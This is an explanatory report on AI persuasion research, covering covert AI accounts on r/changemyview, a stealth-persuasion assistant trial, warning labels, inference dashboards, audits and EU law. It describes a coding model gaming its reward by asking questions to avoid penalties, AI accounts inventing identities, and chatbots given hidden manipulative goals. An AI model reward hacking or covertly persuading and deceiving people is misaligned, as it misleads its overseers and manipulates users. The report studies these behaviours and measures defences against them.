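Approval training can now run almost continuously. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. That model also found shortcuts. At one point, it avoided penalties for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

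Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is plausible when the users are programmers, who soon find out whether their code runs. But someone whose chatbot agrees that his sister is jealous of him may stop speaking to her and never learn that the chatbot was wrong.

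## Covert persuasion in everyday use: a Reddit forum and an eight-week trial

In most of the persuasion experiments so far, people signed up for a study and researchers chose the subject. Two field experiments came closer to ordinary life. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum without telling anyone, which caused a scandal. A team in the United States then gave volunteers an assistant that covertly argued with them about one policy for eight weeks, and it barely changed their views.

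### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". The forum is convenient for studying persuasion because users themselves record when they change their minds.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to posts there. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and neither its moderators nor its users knew about the experiment. According to the anonymous draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, the model received only the post. In the second, it also received personal facts about the poster. In the third, the researchers used a model they had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

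The personal facts came from another language model, which read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the model looked for clues such as regional slang, mentions of college or parenting, and which forums the poster used. Its instructions falsely stated that these users had consented.

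For each post, the system then wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model judged them in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that its speed wouldn't look suspicious.

### What the withdrawn draft reported

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
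| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. If the three AI groups were about the same size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of generic replies to about 10 in favour of personalised ones. The result is consistent with the laboratory finding that a profile adds little to political persuasion, but is much too imprecise to confirm it.

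The gap between AI and humans is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't randomise who replied. The human figure averages over everyone who commented, including people who wrote a quick line, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. In their draft, the researchers partly address this by comparing the AI with individual users, and the personalised replies rank in the top 2% even among experienced debaters. But some AI accounts also claimed experiences and identities they didn't have, which honest debaters can't do.

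The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people were more likely to delete a post when no reply had impressed them, the remaining posts would exaggerate the AI's success.

Nobody is likely to settle these questions. The draft is a short summary that the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running, and they later promised not to publish the results or use the data again. Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI's comments, but the archive doesn't record which treatment each comment belonged to, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison between personalised and generic replies.

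### A profile, with hardly any conversation

This was profile-based personalisation, since the system made its guesses about the person before writing to them. The released archive contains 1,532 AI comments on 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never posted twice in the same thread. The deltas therefore came mostly from single messages, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about adapting to someone's replies.

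In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive and found that 46% of the comments targeted an identity and 43% adopted one, for instance by claiming to be an immigrant or a lawyer. Almost two thirds appealed to first-hand experience, which a language model doesn't have.

The 46% figure probably overstates how much the AI tailored its comments. Jaidka and Ahmed defined targeting as a reference to the characteristics of the person the AI was answering, but their examples include comments that only mention teenagers or American tourists. A discussion of tourism would mention tourists no matter who started it. The figures for invented identities are more troubling, because readers had no way to check the identities, and a comment from a supposed rape survivor gets its force from the claim that the events really happened.

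### The response

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed some of the identities the AI had assumed, including a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators had complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. They also said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee, which had approved arguments based on people's values.

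The researchers defended the study by saying that people come to this forum asking for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. The first point is somewhat persuasive, but people were asking other people for those arguments, and would probably have given less weight to a personal story if they had known that software had made it up.

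The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. This method is much less intrusive, but it can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes an outside critic, the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Another outside critic, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell laboratory that studies online communities, worried that people might stop debating on the forum if they suspected they were talking to bots.

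When the university's ethics committee reviewed the project in 2024, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. This advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator, but said the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

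Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish their results, and the university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand.

According to the draft, no user ever suspected the accounts of being AI. Reddit, however, told Research Live that it had identified most of them before the researchers disclosed the experiment. That fits the moderators' list, which named only 13 of the 34 accounts as still active. But Reddit evidently didn't catch them soon enough to prevent more than 1,500 comments.

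### An assistant with a hidden instruction

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed to take part in a study. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and had web search, file uploads and a voice mode. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and told them that they might encounter persuasive information, but not its topic.

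For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version of the assistant, so that they could get used to it. The researchers paid them to complete tasks such as planning a trip, and invited those who already used another AI to bring their preferences with them. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) had an assistant whose system prompt told it to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally.
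- The control group (1,106) kept the ordinary assistant.
- The overt group (632) also kept the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The assistant argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. Velez and colleagues chose this policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money.

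| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Median words about basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Rated as trying to persuade, in standard deviations above control | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rated as biased, in standard deviations above control | 0.12 | 1.28 |

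One open conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for change in one direction. They also asked about basic income every week of the trial and found no clear effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

### Why the effect was so small

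The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to see a mention, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to the assistant's daily digest and some suggested questions about money to its home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention.

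Even when the assistant mentioned basic income, it didn't always argue its assigned side. For example, its criticisms often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points.

To estimate the effect on those people, one can't simply compare them with the rest of the stealth group. Someone who often asks about redundancy pay would hear more about basic income, and might also have been changing their mind anyway. Velez and colleagues instead divided the difference between the randomised groups by the extra share of people reached:

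effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The exact figure is 0.068, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.136. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear the assigned argument. That assumption is slightly doubtful, since some people heard a more balanced mention, but this is unlikely to change the result much.

If rarity alone explained the small effect, the people reached would have moved by 0.36, the same as those who had the overt conversation. About half were reached, so the average effect would have been roughly 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18. The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so something else must have greatly weakened the persuasion.

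One likely reason is that the mentions were short. In the earlier political experiments, chatbots that made more claims were more persuasive, and 54 words in the middle of an answer about something else can't hold many claims.

A pilot study on the same platform suggests that secrecy by itself doesn't make persuasion weak. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to emphasise social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced view. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The persuasion was also covert, but people had come to talk about the subject and the assistant could argue at length.

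Another reason may be that the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read their only mention of basic income six weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. These people weren't randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

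The tenfold gap might therefore have been smaller a month later. If the overt effect faded to a little over a third of its original size, as it did in the British experiments with GPT-4o, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.13, still almost four times the stealth effect. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey after four weeks but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, so they don't know how long the overt effect lasted.

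They also tested whether hearing more arguments persuaded people more. To predict how often each person would create an opening for persuasion, they replayed people's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction added. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 conversations in which the AI tried to persuade them, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded than the bottom third.

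This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each persuasive conversation had contributed equally to the overall effect, one extra conversation would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this test to detect. The test can't rule out that repetition makes persuasion slightly more effective, but it does make a large cumulative effect unlikely.

### What people noticed

People in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations in each case. These differences are small and only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions (p = 0.049). But they are about three times as large as the change in attitudes, so an operator would have put users off the assistant more than it persuaded them.

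The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so participants had a reason to keep using the assistant even if they disliked it, while an ordinary user could switch to a competitor.

Arguing harder would probably have reduced users' goodwill further. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from real stealth conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A model trained to predict people's preferences scored the original stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply brought up basic income. No users judged these replies, but it isn't surprising that someone asking for help with a budget would prefer not to get a speech about basic income.

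The assistant in this trial adapted to each person by arguing against a view they had stated in a survey and by waiting for a suitable moment in the conversation to do so. No group had an assistant that raised basic income at random moments, so we can't tell whether the waiting made the arguments more persuasive or just less irritating.

### Do natural openings limit covert persuasion?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company can't easily persuade people both effectively and secretly by changing a chatbot's instructions. Waiting for natural openings means reaching few people, and with weak arguments, but people will notice if the chatbot forces the subject. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and quickly attracted attention.

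Simon (2026) made a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, before the trial's results came out. He thinks getting and holding people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion is somewhat cheaper than traditional campaigning once the cost of reaching people is included, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter compared with $100. The company behind a popular chatbot already has people's attention, though mostly for whatever they came to ask.

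Basic income was also unusually easy to raise. On the researchers' platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Velez and colleagues add that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade.

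These percentages make the opportunities look rarer than they are because they are shares of conversations, not of people. In the trial, 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of the group. If 0.5% of conversations were about elections, someone who has ten conversations a week would average two or three a year on that subject, and one of those might come just before a vote.

An operator can also create some openings. The news story and suggested questions nearly doubled the share of people reached in three weeks, although users still decided what to talk about. Any company that controls a chatbot's home page could do the same, and neither feature needs to contain an argument. Creating more openings doesn't solve the problem of weak mentions, however.

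The argument applies least to shopping. Someone who asks an assistant to recommend a book has already given it an opportunity to persuade them, as has anyone who asks directly about a policy or a candidate. Most people in the book experiment didn't notice that their assistant was promoting sponsored titles.

### How far the trial can be generalised

Some features of the trial probably made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasion, which could have put them on their guard. The assistant also argued one policy at a time, whereas a company might give every answer a slight political slant. Velez and colleagues think outsiders could detect a general slant more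 easily because it would affect so many answers.

Other parts of the study's design probably made the effect larger. The researchers picked a subject on which opinions change easily, paid people to keep using the assistant and added features to create openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

It's hard to say which set of limits matters more. The first set mostly concerns how strongly the assistant argued, and the pilot suggests that a hidden instruction can have several times the effect when the assistant can argue properly. But in ordinary use, the assistant would have to find people who wanted to discuss the subject. A small effect can also matter if enough people use the system. A shift of one percentage point among a million voters would be 10,000 votes, although the trial can't confirm that any votes changed.

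### Steering moral judgements

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion in conversations that were already about the subject. Fifty-three young adults at the University of Hong Kong read short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to change their rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the case above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed four other cases with a neutral chatbot, which avoided the moral question.

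The table shows average ratings for the 47 people who came back two weeks later. Only 26 of them had given a low enough rating for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the chatbot's direction, whichever direction that was, and the shift was still there two weeks later. According to the paper's abstract, the effect grew stronger during those weeks, but the further change could easily have been due to chance. The chatbot had much less influence on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Their preferences shifted modestly overall straight after the conversation, but that shift had disappeared by the follow-up.

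The design makes the chatbot's effect hard to separate from regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, and people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one, even if nobody talks to them in between. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the same direction as this tendency. The neutral cases in the table can't be used to estimate its size, because they mix high and low ratings, whose changes would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out. The most convincing check would be to see whether neutral cases that started above 5 also fell.

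The neutral conversations also didn't involve any moral discussion, so some people might have softened their judgement just from thinking about the manager for longer, even if the chatbot hadn't argued for leniency.

Teng and colleagues say that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but they don't report asking them. They infer it because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But someone can recognise that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it. Velez and colleagues did ask participants whether the assistant seemed to be trying to persuade people, and found a small difference even though the assistant rarely raised its subject.

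The persistence is easier to believe, since other chatbot conversations have had effects that lasted for weeks, but two weeks is a short time. In the social-media pilot, which had far more participants, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

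## Making adaptation visible: warnings, user profiles on display and outside tests

In the book experiment, a "Sponsored" label made no clear difference to what shoppers chose. But a label is only one kind of disclosure. An operator could tell people:

1. that the speaker is an AI;
2. that it has a goal, such as selling a loan;
3. that it has inferred something about them;
4. that its reply changed as a result.

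Even if a lender's assistant said in its first line that it was an AI, a borrower who needed money by Friday would not know why it showed her the expensive loan first.

The second disclosure has the best evidence. A short warning that a chatbot may be trying to persuade people makes it less persuasive, but a warning can also make people resist accurate information. Evidence on the third and fourth comes from prototypes and small user studies. Outsiders can also test for the fourth without the operator's help.

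### Saying that it is an AI

Telling people they are talking to an AI can make them less guarded. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments with a colleague, Jung, in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but the partner was always a language model arguing against their initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

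In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't hold an opinion, or that its position was hard-coded, so there was little point in arguing. Tomaino believes people who don't argue back become more open to the other side. This is plausible but less certain than the main result, because in the experiments he describes, the researchers controlled what people believed about their partner, not how much they argued.

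Telling people that a chatbot is an AI seems to give them little protection against its arguments, but that is no reason to let chatbots pose as people. The comparison group had a false belief about their partner, whereas anyone who opens ChatGPT already knows it is an AI. On r/changemyview, disclosure would also have revealed that the life stories were invented.

### Warning people that it may have a goal

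Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that chatbots can "have motives beyond just providing accurate information", that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 people then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's view unless they started near the middle of the scale.

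The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This figure is the average of the percentage reductions for each topic. On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the change by 2.06 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain, so "roughly one-half" is a loose estimate. The true share could also be higher, because some of the change without a warning may be regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent.

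Some people in the second experiment also learned that the AI had an instruction to persuade them, and in which direction. Their attitudes changed 3.50 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.23 points less for people who got only the general warning. Knowing the goal therefore added almost nothing, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. Perhaps the general warning had already made people suspicious of whatever the chatbot told them. Their trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be chance.

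Suspicion of a chatbot helps people when it is misleading them, but not when it is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

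Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a 0-to-4 scale among people who saw no warning, and by 0.93 among those who had read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources sympathetic to the party they opposed. It fell by 0.86 with a stronger warning that also included information about the possible politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photo of him with a politician from that party. That is 28% less persuasion than without a warning (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

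Democrats and Republicans read opposite accounts of ChatGPT's bias, which can't both be right, yet there was no clear difference in how well the warning worked on the two groups. So anyone could protect a false belief by calling the chatbot partisan. The stronger warning also made people trust AI chatbots in general slightly less and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

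People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. This fits Tomaino's explanation, since here people argued more and were persuaded less.

Both partisan warnings worked better than a note saying models have biases that developers try to correct. Orchinik and Rand's general warning may have worked because it mentioned manipulation and did not offer that reassurance.

### Warnings during the conversation

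A warning at the start of a chat can't identify which of the chatbot's replies people should question. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog beside the chat window that barked when a separate model detected a manipulative tactic. In the study, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. At one of these points, it praised one hotel warmly and gave a single flat sentence to another that was cheaper and had better reviews.

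People who got no warning went where the chatbot steered them 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for people who got alerts they could dismiss. When people had to write a reply to each alert before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from either. Briefings beforehand had no clear effect, but with only about 30 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so this result doesn't contradict the political experiments.

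The alerts changed what people did, but 80% of participants never flagged any of the chatbot's attempts at manipulation, even though they could flag any message that seemed manipulative. A warning can apparently help people who wouldn't have spotted the tactic or who don't think it worth reporting.

Whether they made better decisions is less clear. One tactic was a compliment followed by a suggestion, and the suggestion itself might have been good. The trial also had no group in which the dog barked at harmless moments, so perhaps any interruption would have made people pickier.

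Because the monitor is separate from the chatbot, an independent organisation could run it. But it reads only the conversation, so it can't show what the chatbot has assumed about the user or how the chatbot would have answered someone else.

### The TalkTuner dashboard

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype that adds a panel to a chat window. The panel shows the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status. Each estimate starts as "unknown" and gains a confidence percentage as the conversation goes on.

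The readings come from linear probes, which the researchers trained on 13,900 invented conversations with the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. A second set of probes lets users change the guesses. If someone sets the gender to male, the software adds a multiple of that probe's weights to the model's activations, and the model rewrites its answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues later changed activations in the same way.

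To check that this worked, the researchers asked 30 questions for each trait and made the model treat the user as a member of contrasting groups, such as college graduates and people with little schooling. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right groups at least 93% of the time. Some of the changes were alarming. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socio-economic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

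Nineteen people then tried the system, asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the panel identified their age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses. The panel is meant to explain such behaviour, and it did so by showing that the model had classified him as a woman.

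Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got only eight days after setting his socioeconomic status to low. A woman got better answers when the system treated her as a man, which she said made her sad. Participants strongly wanted to see the model's guesses about them, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7, although five found the guesses uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy.

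Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and the study didn't test whether the panel improved anyone's decisions or made them harder to persuade. The panel's controls also exaggerate the effect of a trait. Setting a trait such as poverty to 100% shows how the model answers when it rates the user as certainly poor, but not how much an uncertain estimate affected the original answer.

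The panel also shows only four traits, chosen by its designers. The woman wouldn't learn from it that a lender's assistant had responded to her Friday deadline, or that the lender wanted to sell the quick loan. Building such a panel requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can do it only for models with public weights. For ChatGPT or Claude, the company would have to provide it.

Later researchers have reused parts of the method. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to push a model towards "no information" but mostly failed, which is a problem for anyone who would rather erase a guess than correct it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the dashboard and applies probes and steering to deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama 3.1 8B. Someone asking for advice about a family quarrel might find a measure of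 the model's sycophancy more useful than its guess at their age.

### What people expect a model to infer, and what they accept

People would need a panel less if they knew what their messages revealed. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short invented comments, each containing clues to one of eight traits, such as income, age or relationship status. Participants did only slightly better than chance at guessing which traits a language model could infer.

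The researchers then revealed the trait and asked people to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Most people paraphrased, which worked least well, probably because new wording often leaves the clue in place. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better. ChatGPT rewrote the comments better than people did, but using it requires showing it the original comment.

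Nearly half of the participants were concerned once they knew what a model could infer, but people seem more relaxed about inferences from their own chats. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users. A request for help with a sick-leave email, for example, might let a model infer something about a person's health and their relationship with their manager. The users judged 215 such inferences and were more often curious than distressed.

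Most participants still found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. People willing to give researchers their chat histories are probably less worried about privacy than most. Also, the study showed participants inferences that a model could make, which ChatGPT had not necessarily made.

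If these preferences are typical, a display of inferences should also show who receives them and for what purpose. The memory pages in current products show less. Users can read and delete stored facts about themselves, but a stored fact such as "has a fever" is different from the inference that someone may have a long-term illness.

### Testing with matched conversations

An outside auditor can check whether a signal changes a chat system's replies without seeing the system's instructions or activations. The auditor writes two versions of a conversation that differ only in that signal, sends each many times and compares the replies. For the lender's assistant, one version would mention the landlord and the Friday deadline, and the other would leave them out. If the assistant puts the expensive loan first more often when the auditor mentions them, and the difference is larger than chance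 would explain, the assistant is responding to them.

Suppose the assistant puts the expensive loan first in 10% of conversations without the deadline and in 20% with it. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of conversations needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

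n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Software can hold 200 conversations per version cheaply, but smaller or rarer effects take many more:

| What the auditor is trying to detect | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| A rise from 10% to 20% | About 200 |
| A rise from 10% to 15% | About 680 |
| A rise from 10% to 12% | About 3,800 |
| A rise from 10% to 20% in only 2% of users, testing a random mix of users | About 356,000 |

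In the last row, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.2% because nothing changes for the other 98% of users. As in Williams and colleagues' simulation, a test that includes nobody from the affected group would miss the change, but testing that group directly brings the number back down to about 200.

Auditors will find it hard to know which group to test, because the cue can be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. They could test 20 possible cues separately, using a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. That would take about 370 conversations per version, or 14,800 in all, which is affordable, but they would still miss any cue they hadn't thought to include.

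How the auditor expresses a signal matters too, as Tonneau and colleagues' comparison of names and dialects showed. Long conversations are harder to match because the two versions soon diverge, and prepared messages may then stop making sense. A language model can play the user instead, but its reactions add variation unrelated to the signal.

### Counting tactics is not enough

Measuring whether a conversation manipulates someone is much harder than counting how often a loan comes first. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows why counting manipulative tactics instead can mislead an auditor. In March 2026, the Google DeepMind team reported nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

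The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. A third of participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to one that also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The researchers measured whether people strengthened an opinion, reversed one, agreed to an action such as signing a petition, or gave up part of their bonus.

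| Subject | Chatbots compared with cards | Effect of telling the chatbot to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both did better on three of the four outcomes | No clear difference |
| Investments | Both did better on three of the four outcomes | Strengthened more opinions |
| Health supplements | Only the one told to manipulate did better, and only at reversing opinions | Reversed more opinions |

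In the policy conversations, another language model checked the replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and in 8.8% of the other chatbot's replies, but the first chatbot was not clearly more persuasive. The researchers didn't count tactics in the other two subjects, where the instruction sometimes did help the chatbot persuade people.

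Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Still, they are another reason not to assume all tactics work equally well.

An audit that only counts tactics could therefore give two equally persuasive chatbots very different scores. It could also miss the book assistant's main methods, because the eight tactics don't include adding caveats about a rival book or describing it dully. The count doesn't measure how much people are influenced, but it is still useful if manipulation is wrong even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues argue.

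Results from one country may not apply in another. In a Google DeepMind study, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The company was testing its own model, so this was not an independent audit, but it published its methods for others to use.

Measuring the effect on people is expensive, and having a language model estimate it from the transcripts would be much cheaper. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden goal, such as making the person dependent on it or getting them to spend more. Those conversations moved people's beliefs by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and giving the model a profile of the person made little difference (10.4 points with it and 9.7 without).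 In that experiment, at least, telling people the goal would have helped them more than showing them the profile.

Other language models read the conversations and predicted how far each person's beliefs would move. They were moderately accurate about who would change more (correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5), but they consistently underestimated how much people changed. An auditor who relied on these predictions could therefore approve a system that was influencing people considerably. The auditor might be able to correct for the underestimate, but only after measuring the effect on some real people.

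## What the law forbids and what it requires to be disclosed

Suppose a regulator uses matched conversations to show that a lender's assistant puts an expensive loan first whenever a customer mentions a deadline. This adaptation alone does not prove that the lender has broken the law. In the European Union, whether it is illegal depends largely on how much harm it is likely to cause. The closest American and Chinese rules mostly cover companion apps, and some of their strongest protections apply only to children.

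### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, lists the practices the Act bans outright. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulative techniques. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, which must all be met:

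1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

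The guidelines are the best indication of how regulators will read the Act, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too briefly to notice, work below the level of awareness. They matter less for chat systems because users can read every word. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit people's biases or weaknesses. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses someone's personal data to tailor persuasive messages, to the point of causing significant harm.

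The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it can apply to the open manipulation that Klenk describes as well as the hidden kind that concerns Susser and colleagues.

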